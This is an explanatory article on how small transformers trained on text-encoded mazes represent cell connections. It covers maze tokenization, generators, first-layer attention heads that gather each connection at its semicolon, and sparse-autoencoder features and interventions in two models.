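# How transformers trained on mazes represent which cells are connected

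## Tokenized mazes and the models trained on them

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and predicts which token comes next. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights, and it is very hard to work out from the weights how they arrive at an answer. Some researchers therefore study much smaller transformers on tasks with fully known solutions, such as solving mazes. They write mazes as text, train a transformer to continue each one with the shortest path from an origin to a target, and then examine the vectors inside the trained network for a record of which cells are connected.

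Much of this work comes from a loose group of collaborators who met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms research teams. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) laid out their plan to find out whether a transformer can learn to search, computing possible future steps before it outputs the next one, or whether it relies on shortcuts that happen to fit the training mazes. A search needs some record of the maze, and most of what the group has published since concerns that record.

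### From maze to text

Every maze starts from a lattice, the square grid of cells before anyone draws walls on it. Two neighbouring cells either have an open passage between them, which is a connection, or they have a wall. A cell's name gives its row and then its column, counting from zero at the top left, so (1,0) lies directly below (0,0). Take a 3×3 maze with eight connections:

```
(0,0)--(0,1)--(0,2)
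                |
(1,0)--(1,1)--(1,2)
  |             |
(2,0)--(2,1)  (2,2)
```

The lattice has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells. Eight pairs are connected, and the other four have a wall between them: (0,0) and (1,0); (0,1) and (1,1); (1,1) and (2,1); (2,1) and (2,2). If the origin is (0,0) and the target is (1,0), the wall between them forces a detour of five steps: right along the top row, down, and back left along the middle row. The path has one fork, at (1,2), where the other branch leads only to (2,2), a dead end.

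Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, introduced maze-dataset, the Python library that turns such a maze into text. It gives each cell one token of its own. "(1,0)" is a single symbol, with no built-in relation to its neighbour (1,1) or to any other cell. A connection takes up four tokens: the first cell, a connector (a double-headed arrow), the second cell and a semicolon. The library writes out all the connections in random order, then the origin, the target and the path, with a marker token before and after each part. With plain names in place of the markers, the example maze becomes:

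```
list-start
  (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ;  (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ;  (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ;  (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ;
  (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ;  (0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;  (1,0) ↔ (2,0) ;  (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ;
list-end
origin-start (0,0) origin-end
target-start (1,0) target-end
path-start (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,0) path-end
```

The first part is the connection list, which the papers call the adjacency list. Each entry is four tokens long and ends with a semicolon. If list-start is at position 0, the semicolons are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32, and the two cells of a connection are always one and three positions before its semicolon. The entries are in random order. The five steps of the path use entries 3, 6, 1, 8 and 4, so connections that meet in the maze can be far apart in the text.

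No token marks a wall. As tilmanr and colleagues explain, a wall is just a missing connection. The wall between (0,0) and (1,0), for example, can be inferred only because that pair is missing from the eight entries.

During training, the network receives whole sequences like this one, which is 48 tokens long, and learns to predict the next token. To test it, researchers supply only the prompt, which is the first 41 tokens, through path-start. They append the token to which the network assigns the highest probability and repeat until it produces path-end. The result is called a rollout. This procedure allows steps through walls and jumps across the grid, and the trained models do sometimes pass through walls. The network learns to avoid such moves only from the training examples. tilmanr and colleagues compare this with the way language models learn grammar from examples, without any rule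 that enforces it.

Users can choose from 5.9 million variants of this format, according to *maze_dataset.tokenization*, the current documentation for this part of the maze-dataset library. For example, they can list walls instead of connections, write each connection in both directions, or split a cell into separate tokens for row and column. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) warn in *maze-dataset* that transformers can be quite sensitive to such details and may even use delimiter tokens to carry out steps of reasoning. The most closely studied models all use the format shown above, so findings about them could differ in another format, especially findings that involve the semicolon.

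### How the library generates mazes

The standard generator in maze-dataset, defined in *maze_dataset.generation.generators*, uses randomized depth-first search. It starts with every wall in place and one cell on a stack, a pile it always takes from the top. At each step, it takes the top cell and checks for unvisited neighbours. If there are any, it picks one at random and opens the wall between the two cells. It then puts the old cell back on the stack, in case other neighbours remain, and places the new cell on top. If there are none, it moves on to the next cell down.

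This procedure can carve the example maze starting from (2,1). It goes left to (2,0), up to (1,0), right to (1,1) and (1,2), then down to (2,2), which has no unvisited neighbours. It then backs up to (1,2), which does have one, and carves (0,2), (0,1) and (0,0).

The maze has no loops because the program only opens a wall towards a cell it has not visited. It is a spanning tree, so exactly one path without backtracking joins any two cells. An n×n maze of this kind has n² − 1 connections, which is 8 for the example and 35 for a 6×6 maze. Those 35 connections take up 140 tokens. A user can also cap the number of cells the program visits, which produces a sparse maze that covers only part of the lattice.

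Forkless mazes come from the same program, except that it never puts the old cell back on the stack. It therefore carves a single corridor and stops at the first dead end. In the run above, it would have stopped at (2,2) without reaching any of the top row. Each cell has at most two connections, so a solver only has to choose which direction to leave the origin and then follow the corridor.

Percolation opens a connection between each pair of neighbouring cells with probability p, independently of the others. On its own this can leave parts of the grid cut off, so the maze studies combine it with depth-first search and keep every connection that either method produces. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), which uses the same library, equivalently describes making a depth-first maze and then opening each remaining wall with probability p. A 6×6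 depth-first maze has 25 walls between neighbouring cells, so at p = 0.1 percolation opens two or three of them on average, and each one adds a loop. If it opened the wall between (0,0) and (1,0) in the example, the shortest path would shrink from five steps to one. Loops can also produce two shortest paths, and a model that outputs the one missing from the data set is then counted as wrong.

After generating a maze, the library randomly picks an origin and a target that can reach each other, then computes the shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm. The same method also works for mazes much larger than those in the interpretability work. For *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), another group generated 100,000 depth-first mazes per size, from 5×5 to 30×30, and used them alongside mazes in a different format that comes from research on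 A*.

### Inside the network

A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it looks up in a learned table. Each layer then adds the result of its computation to the vector at each position in the text. This running sum is called the residual stream, and in the maze models it is between 128 and 512 numbers wide. Each layer passes information to the next through the residual stream, so it is the natural place to look for a map of the maze.

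The embedding table is the same for every maze, so it can hold facts about the lattice but not the walls of a particular maze. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found that, over short distances, cells closer together on the grid had more similar embeddings. The model learned this in training, since nothing in the vocabulary initially makes (0,0) more like (1,0) than like (2,2). The embeddings of (0,0) and (1,0) are similar whether or not a wall separates the cells, so the network has to work out from each prompt which neighbours are connected.

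Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of what it copies from them to the residual stream. The head's query-key part determines where it attends, and a separate value-output part determines what it copies and in what form. Each layer has several heads in parallel, followed by a feed-forward part (an MLP) that transforms the vector at each position separately.

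A head can copy only from the current position and earlier ones, so no vector in the connection list can depend on the origin or the target, which come later in the text. For a given connection list, a model therefore stores the same information at those positions whatever the endpoints are. A single vector can draw on the connections, the origin and the target together only at the end of the prompt.

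Attention alone does not account for token order, so transformers need some way to encode position. With learned positions, the network learns one vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the embedding of the token there. With rotary positions, the network instead rotates the vectors that the attention heads compare. The angle of rotation grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

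A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors once the model itself is finished. Suppose the fact of interest is the wall below (0,0). The researchers collect residual-stream vectors R from many mazes and look for a fixed direction p such that

R · p > 0.5 when the wall is present, and R · p ≤ 0.5 when it is absent.

If this works on new mazes, the vector contains the fact in a form that is easy to read. This doesn't show that the model uses the fact, because it might be a by-product that no later layer uses.

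A probe also finds only the properties researchers choose to test for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without being given a list of properties. An SAE is a second network trained to represent each internal vector using a few active features from a large set, and to reconstruct the original vector from them. The SAEs in the maze work have four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Researchers then check which features activate for which facts about the maze, such as the connection between (1,2) and (1,1).

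To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change an internal vector while the model is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In the example maze, they could write a false connection between (0,0) and (1,0) into the model's vectors without changing the prompt. If the model uses that record to choose its path, it should now step straight from the origin to the target. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) showed that a probe can also be used to intervene. He used the probe's directions to alter the board encoded by a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, and the model then made moves that were legal on the altered board.

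### Four models

Most of the evidence on mazes in this format comes from two papers, each of which examines two models closely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2023) studied the models hallway and jirpy. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied Stan and Terry in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Parameters | Positions | Training mazes | Accuracy |
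|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 6 | 4 | 128 | about 1.2M | learned | 3 million forkless mazes | 38.3% |
| jirpy | 12 | 16 | 256 | about 9.6M | learned | 5 million sparse mazes of varying size, with forks | 82.4% |
| Stan | 6 | 8 | 512 | 19.2M | learned | loop-free mazes, full 5×5 and sparse 6×6, placed on a 7×7 lattice | 96.6% |
| Terry | 6 | 4 | 512 | 19.0M | rotary | same as Stan | 94.3% |

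The accuracy column mixes two measures. For Stan and Terry, it gives the maze-solving accuracy that Spies and colleagues report. For the older models, it gives the share of rollouts that exactly match the shortest path on new 6×6 mazes, which are forkless for hallway and depth-first for jirpy. Hallway's 38.3% is surprisingly low for the kind of maze it was trained on. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that 6×6 mazes give shorter prompts than those it was trained on, but it does no better on 7×7 forkless mazes (36.3%). A good part of the error comes from the first step, which hallway gets right 71.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a random step further along the corridor.

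*Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) gives contradictory parameter counts for its hallway and jirpy models. The main text and the group's poster list 1.24 million for hallway and 9.64 million for jirpy, but a table in the appendix swaps the two figures. The layer sizes show that the appendix is wrong. A standard transformer layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights, which comes to 1.18 million for hallway's six layers and 9.44 million for jirpy's twelve.

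Hallway was trained to predict every token in the sequence, including the connection list, while jirpy was trained to predict only the path and its markers. Most of a shuffled list is unpredictable, but only (0,1) or (1,0) can follow "(0,0) ↔", so learning which cells are neighbours on the lattice improves hallway's predictions there. Predicting the list did not reduce jirpy's loss, so any record of the connections that it builds presumably formed because it helped with the path. Jirpy is therefore better suited to testing whether path-finding alone produces a map. Its task was also harder, because hallway's never required comparing branches at a fork.

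Spies and colleagues trained a large batch of models with varying settings and kept the best one for each way of encoding position. Stan and Terry are almost the same size. Stan has 262,144 more parameters, which make up its 512 × 512 table of learned positions. No training maze fills the 7×7 lattice, but the smaller mazes sit in different places on it, so all 49 cell tokens appear during training. This let the researchers test the models on full 7×7 mazes, which have 48 connections and longer prompts than any in training. Across the whole batch, only models with rotary positions solved any mazes with prompts of a length not seen in training.

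### What would count as a map

The prompt lists all eight connections in the example maze, which is enough to redraw the grid. The embeddings of those tokens carry this information, so finding it somewhere in the network would not be surprising. The questions worth answering are where the network combines the separate entries, in what form it stores them, and whether its choice of path depends on what it stores.

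A network could get much of the path right without a map of the maze. One that had learned only the lattice would step from (0,0) directly to (1,0), through the wall. But one that looked up the current cell in the list at every step, and moved to a connected cell it had not just left, would respect every wall and follow the example correctly as far as (1,2). At that fork, the list connects the current cell to both (1,1) and (2,2), and looking up one cell gives no reason to prefer either. The network might still guess right by picking the cell nearer to the target on the lattice, which happens to be correct here. So a correct path through one maze is weak evidence of how the network found it.

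A full map, however, is easy to specify. It has one yes-or-no value for each pair of neighbouring cells, which makes twelve values for the example and sixty for a 6×6 maze. The library stores mazes in much the same way, with one array for downward connections and one for rightward connections. Researchers can therefore score a candidate map value by value against the true maze, which is rarely possible with a language model's representation of the real world.

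Spies and colleagues look for a "world model" in their transformers. They concede that the term has no universally agreed definition and adopt one from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, for whom world models are "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations of properties of [a model's] input domain". "Structure-preserving" means that the representation mirrors how the environment is put together, which in a maze means which cells connect to which, and "causally efficacious" means that the model's behaviour depends on the representation. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition, but testing the second requires an intervention. Spies and colleagues add that the representation has to preserve only as much structure as the task demands, so a model could meet the definition without the full map. In the example, the corridor from (1,0) through (2,0)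 to (2,1) lies beyond the target and makes no difference to the path, so a vector at the end of the prompt could omit it. The vectors in the connection list cannot omit connections on this basis, because the target comes after them.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), which builds on the maze experiments, argues for looking for several complementary mechanisms rather than one self-contained world model at one layer. Some of these mechanisms represent the structure of the environment, while others track the current situation or turn both into a prediction. For a maze, this would mean explaining separately how a model records the connections, how it tracks the current cell and the target, and how it uses these to predict the next step.

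## How attention heads gather each connection

A maze model's cell embeddings roughly encode the layout of the lattice, but not where the walls are. Attention heads in the first layer begin to add this information by combining information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them.

### What a cell's embedding contains

To see how training arranges the cell tokens, Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared two distances for pairs of cells in hallway and jirpy. The first is the Manhattan distance on the lattice, which adds the difference in rows to the difference in columns and ignores walls, so (0,0) and (2,2) are 4 apart. The second is the Manhattan distance between the two cells' embeddings, which adds the absolute differences across all 128 dimensions in hallway or all 256 in jirpy. The two distances rise together only over short ranges, so the embeddings reflect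 a cell's surroundings better than its place on the whole grid.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that closeness in the text can't explain this on its own, because the connection list is in random order. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the training text still has plenty of evidence about which cells lie next to each other. Shuffling changes the order of the entries, but the two cells inside an entry are always neighbours and always two positions apart. Successive cells on a path are also neighbours.

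But the embedding table is the same for every maze, so it can at best reflect what is true across all the training mazes. In a 6×6 depth-first maze, 58% of neighbouring pairs are connected, and cells that aren't neighbours are never connected. So closeness on the lattice is a useful first guess about connections, but it is often wrong.

Work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, shows a similar split between what training fixes and what the prompt supplies. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths in pieces of one large background graph. The background graph, like the lattice, stayed the same throughout training, and each prompt listed the edges of only one piece. When the researchers prompted a trained model with a single node, it predicted that node's neighbours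 in the background graph. In models that represented each token with 192 numbers, the embeddings alone were enough to recover all the neighbours. In models that used half as many numbers, the information was spread more evenly over the layers.

In an experiment by Dai and colleagues with ten nodes and 40% or 60% of the edges dropped, models soon found correct paths through the background graph every time, but took longer to learn to use only the edges in the prompt. A maze model that learned in this order would learn which cells are neighbours before it learned to avoid walls. Hallway behaves much like a model that stopped at the first stage. On new 6×6 forkless mazes, 87.1% of its rollouts reach the target, but only 54.3% avoid passing through a wall.

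### Bringing two cells to one position

A semicolon's initial vector contains no information about the maze. In Terry, every semicolon starts with the same vector, because rotary position embeddings add nothing to the residual stream. In Stan, the semicolons' initial vectors differ only by the learned vector for each position.

Spies and colleagues found first-layer heads in both models that change this. At each semicolon in the connection list, these connectivity heads attend strongly to the token one position back, the token three positions back, or both. In the example maze, the last entry looks like this:

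| Position | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | (1,2) | ↔ | (1,1) | ; |
| Distance from the semicolon | 3 back | 2 back | 1 back | – |

The heads copy information from the cells at positions 29 and 31 and skip the connector at position 30, which is the same in every entry. After the first layer, the vector at position 32 therefore contains both ends of the connection. All four of Terry's first-layer heads work this way. In Stan, L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7 do. (L0H3 means head 3 in layer 0, with both numbered from zero.) The other five of Stan's eight first-layer heads show no similar pattern.

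Transformers trained on other path-finding tasks perform the same step. For *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. Their prompts list each edge as a pair of nodes with no separator, so the second node's position is the earliest place where the model can combine the pair. The researchers trained linear probes to read the whole edge from that position and scored them by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the first node's position, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because a head there can't attend to the second node, which comes later.

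Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) describe a closer parallel to the semicolon in *Spectral Journey*. They trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, using prompts with a special token after every edge. They shuffled the order of the edges and of the two nodes within each edge. They found second-layer heads that attend to the special tokens after edges containing the current node, and others that attend to those after edges containing the target node. All these special tokens start with the same embedding, so the second layer can distinguish them by node only if the first layer has already added information about each edge's nodes to the token after it.

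Gathering lets a later head find a connection by one of its cells and then copy the other. Suppose the current cell is (1,2). A head that searched the raw list for (1,2) would find the token at position 29, but that token's embedding doesn't indicate that (1,1) comes two tokens later. After the first layer, the vector at position 32 contains both cells.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove a version of this point for directed graphs in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. For a single-layer model to find where the only edge out of a given node leads, the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges, which grows as N² in a dense graph with N nodes. They also construct a two-layer model that performs a full depth-first search with a product of only about N log N. Its first layer only copies from the preceding token.

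The proof doesn't show that a maze model has to gather its connections first. A loop-free maze with N cells has only N − 1 connections, so the lower bound for one layer is no higher than what the two-layer construction uses. The experiments of Cohen and colleagues, in which two-layer models learned the task but one-layer models did not, are more relevant to mazes because they used small, undirected graphs.

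### How the heads find the right cells

The query-key part of a head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it can see. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. In Stan's first layer, each vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so (leaving normalization aside) the score splits into parts:

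score = token match + position match + two mixed terms

The token match compares the query of ";" with the key of a cell such as (1,1). The position match compares the query of position 32 with the key of position 31. The mixed terms compare a token with a position. Spies and colleagues examined the token and position matches separately.

For L0H3, the position match is strongly positive in a roughly diagonal band that appears at every fourth position, where the semicolons are. They conclude that this band is probably why the heads look one and three positions back. The token match scores between ";" and each cell form a checkerboard when plotted on the grid. L0H3 favours cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, such as (1,1), while L0H7 and L0H5 favour cells with an odd sum, such as (1,2).

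An example with invented scores shows how the two matches combine. Suppose that, for L0H3 at position 32, the position match is 8 for the tokens one and three positions back and 0 for all others, and the token match is 3 for even cells and 0 for all other tokens. Then (1,1) scores 11, (1,2) scores 8, even cells earlier in the list score 3, and the remaining tokens score 0. The softmax gives about 95% of the attention to (1,1), 5% to (1,2) and less than 1% to all the other tokens combined. With only the position match, the head would divide its attention equally between (1,1) and (1,2), while with only the token match it would spread most of its attention over every even cell listed so far, including cells from other connections.

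This preference for one parity doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that nearby cells have similar embeddings, even though the nearest cells always have opposite parity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that similarity in hallway and jirpy, and Stan's embeddings may differ. Both findings could also hold in the same model, because a head compares vectors only along certain directions, and two embeddings can be close overall but differ sharply along one of them.

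### Why a checkerboard

The geometry of the grid suggests why the checkerboard would be useful, though Spies and colleagues don't explain this. Neighbouring cells differ by one in either row or column, so every connection joins one even cell and one odd cell. If one head takes the even cell and another takes the odd cell, together they collect both ends of any connection in any maze.

For the example maze, this division would give the following pattern:

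| Semicolon | Connection | Even cell, for L0H3 | Odd cell, for L0H7 and often L0H5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1,2) ↔ (0,2) | (0,2), 1 back | (1,2), 3 back |
| 8 | (2,0) ↔ (2,1) | (2,0), 3 back | (2,1), 1 back |
| 12 | (0,0) ↔ (0,1) | (0,0), 3 back | (0,1), 1 back |
| 16 | (1,1) ↔ (1,0) | (1,1), 3 back | (1,0), 1 back |
| 20 | (2,2) ↔ (1,2) | (2,2), 3 back | (1,2), 1 back |
| 24 | (0,1) ↔ (0,2) | (0,2), 1 back | (0,1), 3 back |
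| 28 | (1,0) ↔ (2,0) | (2,0), 1 back | (1,0), 3 back |
| 32 | (1,2) ↔ (1,1) | (1,1), 1 back | (1,2), 3 back |

L0H3 attends either one or three positions back, depending on which cell is even, and L0H7 does the opposite. Spies and colleagues saw this complementary pattern in Stan's attention on real mazes. L0H5 is less consistent. It splits its attention between the two cells more often than the other heads do, and it sometimes attends to the odd cell when L0H7 doesn't.

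A simpler design would have each head look back a fixed distance. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) uses this design in a theoretical transformer to prove that two layers are enough for a certain kind of graph search. At the token that closes each edge, one first-layer head copies the start of the edge from exactly two positions back into one part of the vector. Another copies the end of the edge from one position back into a different part. This suits directed edges, where the order of the nodes matters.

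The order of the two cells in a connection means nothing in a maze, and the same connection can appear as (1,2) ↔ (1,1) or as (1,1) ↔ (1,2). If heads attended at fixed distances, the weights applied to each cell would depend on the order, so one connection would get two different vectors. Dividing the cells by parity sends (1,1) through L0H3 and (1,2) through L0H7 in either order, which gives the same vector. This advantage is again an inference, but it fits Spies and colleagues' observation that the cells appear in both orders among the inputs that most strongly activate Stan's SAE feature for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5).

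A single head could also make the order irrelevant without the checkerboard, by giving equal weight to both cells, because it would then write the same vector either way. Cohen and colleagues found that models with one head per layer could learn to find paths in undirected graphs, which, unlike a square grid, need not divide into even and odd nodes. Parity seems to be one convenient solution that the grid allows and that Stan happened to learn.

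*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, a 2026 study of a transformer trained on Sudoku, also describes heads that divide up a grid. Heads in the middle layers each concentrate on individual rows, columns or boxes, lowering the scores of digits already present there and raising the scores of absent digits. Rows, columns and boxes are part of the rules of Sudoku, but no rule of the maze task involves parity, so someone who looked only for heads devoted to rows or regions of a maze could easily have missed Stan's arrangement.

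### What the heads write

A head's value-output matrix, W_OV, turns the vector at the attended position into the vector that the head adds at the current one. The first layer works directly on embeddings, so researchers can multiply W_OV by each cell's embedding to see what the head would add. Later layers can be hard to analyse this way because earlier layers have already changed the vectors.

Spies and colleagues did this for every cell and plotted the lengths of the resulting vectors on the grid. For Stan, the same checkerboard appeared. L0H3 writes longer vectors for even cells, and L0H7 and L0H5 mostly do so for odd cells. Each head's own kind of cell therefore gets both larger attention weights and longer vectors. If L0H3 gives a little attention to an odd cell, that cell adds little to the head's output.

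To estimate the vector for a whole connection, they add up the contributions of the three heads:

v = Σₕ Σ꜀ a(h,c) · W_OV(h) · t(c)

Here h runs over L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7, and c runs over the two cells of the connection. The embedding of cell c is t(c), and a(h,c) is head h's attention from the semicolon to that cell, averaged over 100 examples. The sum has six terms because each of the three heads can copy from either cell.

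Take the connection (1,2) ↔ (1,1), and write W₃, W₅ and W₇ for the matrices of the three heads. With invented attention weights that follow the pattern in Stan, the heads contribute:

```
L0H3:   W₃ · [ 0.95 t(1,1) + 0.05 t(1,2) ]
L0H7:   W₇ · [ 0.05 t(1,1) + 0.95 t(1,2) ]
L0H5:   W₅ · [ 0.30 t(1,1) + 0.70 t(1,2) ]
```

W₃ produces a short vector from the odd cell (1,2), and W₇ and W₅ produce short vectors from the even cell (1,1). Dropping those three terms leaves

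v ≈ 0.95 W₃ t(1,1) + 0.95 W₇ t(1,2) + 0.70 W₅ t(1,2).

The connection between (1,2) and (2,2), the other branch at the fork, would have nearly the same formula, with t(2,2) in place of t(1,1). The two vectors share the part that comes from (1,2) and differ in the part that comes from the even cell. In principle, a later head at the current cell (1,2) could use the shared part to find both connections and the other part to tell them apart. The adjacency heads in later layers may or may not work this way.

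The formula is an approximation. It omits Stan's other five first-layer heads, the semicolon's own embedding and the first layer's MLP, all of which can affect the vector that the second layer receives. It also omits what the heads copy from the two cells' position vectors. Even so, its vectors for Stan closely match the features that an SAE learned independently, once Spies and colleagues allowed for a component common to all connections.

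### Where the pattern breaks down

Up to about position 100, Stan's heads attend to the tokens one and three positions back. After that, they attend five and seven back. Since each entry is four tokens long, those positions hold the two cells of the previous connection. The semicolon at position 108, for example, closes entry 27, but the heads attend to positions 103 and 101, which hold the cells of entry 26. A full 6×6 maze has 35 entries, so this affects the last ten or so. If the heads did nothing else, they would record each of those connections one semicolon late and would not record the final one at any semicolon.

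Spies and colleagues report the shift without explaining it, but the training data may be partly responsible. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, and its last semicolon is at position 96. Only the 6×6 mazes in Stan's training set could be longer, and because they were sparse, many would have had far fewer than 35 connections. Stan therefore had fewer examples for learning the later position vectors. Because these vectors are learned, a match between positions 100 and 99 doesn't guarantee one between 104 and 103.

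Terry shows no such shift. With rotary positions, a head that has learned to look one token back can do so at any semicolon. This may be part of why only rotary models solved any mazes whose prompts were longer than those in training, though Spies and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Terry's heads divide the cells less neatly than Stan's. At every semicolon in the list, at least one head attends strongly to each of the two cells, but no head covers all the even cells or all the odd ones. The lengths of the vectors the heads write suggest that each head specialises in even or odd cells within particular regions of the maze, so it might cover the even cells in one corner and the odd cells in another. The heads would still collect both ends of every connection if together they covered the even and odd cells in every region, but Spies and colleagues call this pattern much less striking.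 Still, Terry's semicolons are identical before the first layer, and all four heads in that layer attend to the cells of the connection, so any difference between two connections' semicolons after that layer must have come through those heads.

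## Features for single connections, and what happens when they are switched

After the first layer, the vector at the semicolon that ends each connection contains information about both of the connection's cells. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors to find out whether each connection has its own direction. They then changed the vectors along those directions and checked whether Stan and Terry produced paths as if the maze had gained or lost a connection.

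### Splitting the vectors into features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's vector x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. The standard form is

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training shrinks the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, while a penalty on active features keeps most of f at zero. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, given by one column of W_dec. Raising a feature from 0 to 5 adds five times its direction to the reconstruction, which makes features convenient to intervene on.

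The SAEs for Stan and Terry turn 512 numbers into 2,048 features. The sparsity penalty can leave some features permanently stuck at zero, so Spies and colleagues used ghost gradients, which give inactive features a training signal. After about a million training steps, a token activates an average of 20.9 features in Terry and 28.4 in Stan, or 1% to 1.5% of the total.

To check that the SAEs had not lost anything important, the researchers replaced the original vectors in the models with the SAEs' reconstructions. The average error per token stayed at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. Replacing the vectors with zeros raised the error to 8.52 for Terry and 8.61 for Stan. Because Terry's error changes little even when the whole vector is removed, its unchanged error is much weaker evidence than Stan's that the SAE captures what the later layers use.

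The SAEs were applied right after the first block (the first layer's attention heads and MLP), which is probably the easiest place to find clean features. In a thesis on a transformer trained on a game, Zhang found that readable rules about the game state could predict 35.8% of SAE features in layer 0 almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 6.8% in layer 5. If maze models behave the same way, a connection could have a clean feature after the first layer but a much less readable representation a few layers later.

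### Finding the features for a connection

An SAE's features are unlabeled, so someone has to work out which of the 2,048 represent connections. Spies and colleagues first compared the features active in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections. Adding a connection can change the shortest path, which also changes features related to the path. The relevant features also differed in how much they changed, so the researchers couldn't just pick the feature that changed most.

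They then used decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of threshold tests such as "is feature 250 above 2?". For each connection, they trained a tree to predict whether the connection was present from the SAE features at the semicolon that follows it, using 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. A tree picks out the features that best separate the two groups, regardless of the size of the difference. Using only semicolons in the connection list also excludes the path features, because the origin and target come later in the text.

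Spies and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited than linear probes to finding world models because they need no assumptions about what form the model takes. Training an SAE requires no such assumption, but using the trees does, because their labels are individual connections. The trees could therefore miss a world model built from other units, such as the rows, columns and boxes in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. Most features in the maze SAEs are not connection features. Spies and colleagues describe the most common kind as more distributed and harder to interpret, and suggest that a stronger sparsity penalty might suppress these features.

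### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

In Terry, a single feature is nearly enough to tell whether a connection is present. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). The trees for Stan use two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and one, feature 1422, shared by all of them. Spies and colleagues call feature 1422 a somewhat generic semicolon feature and the arrangement a compositional code. They found the same arrangement in a second SAE trained on Stan, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run.

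The generic feature is a little puzzling, because a feature that was equally strong at every semicolon could not help a tree tell one semicolon from another. Either its strength varies usefully between semicolons, or some of the examples without the connection came from other kinds of token. The inputs that activate it most strongly don't show which explanation is right, since Spies and colleagues see a less obvious trend in them than in those for the connection-specific features.

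The researchers suspect that the two-part code arises because Stan doesn't fully separate a connection from its position in the text. Stan's learned position vectors are mixed in with everything the heads write at a semicolon, whereas Terry has no such vectors. The explanation fits, but it rests on a comparison of two models that also differ in their number of heads.

It isn't obvious that a connection should have a feature of its own in either model, because the first-layer heads just add up what they copy from the two cells. The encoder can turn that sum into a feature for the pair. Suppose a feature receives 1 from the cell (1,2), 1 from (1,1) and a bias of −1.2:

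| Semicolon after | From (1,2) | From (1,1) | Bias | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) ↔ (1,1) | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1,2) ↔ (2,2) | 1 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| (1,1) ↔ (1,0) | 0 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sparsity penalty favours one feature per connection, because a single active feature for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than one for each cell. The SAE also easily has enough features for this, since a 7×7 lattice has only 84 possible connections. So the connection features may partly reflect how SAEs are trained, and Stan's and Terry's later layers could still be treating each vector as two cells. An intervention can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because adding the direction for the pair also adds both cells.

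The five inputs that most strongly activate Terry's feature for (4,4) and (4,5) all list the cells in that order, whereas two of the five for Stan's feature reverse them. This could be chance, since all five would share the same order about one time in sixteen if order made no difference to Terry. But Terry's heads may also write slightly different vectors for the two orders, which would be plausible because they don't divide cells neatly into even and odd as Stan's do.

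### Why a probe might fail where an SAE works

Spies and colleagues think Stan's code explains a difficulty in their earlier work with Ivanitskiy. They had found connections with linear probes but struggled to change a model's behaviour by editing vectors along the probes' directions. All the models in that work used learned positions. If those models used a code like Stan's, pushing a vector along a single probe direction would also change the generic feature.

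For instance, suppose the probe's direction and the generic feature's direction have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Moving the vector 10 units along the probe's direction then also moves it 5 units along the generic one. The resulting vector may be unlike any the model produced for a semicolon in training, and later layers could respond to it unpredictably.

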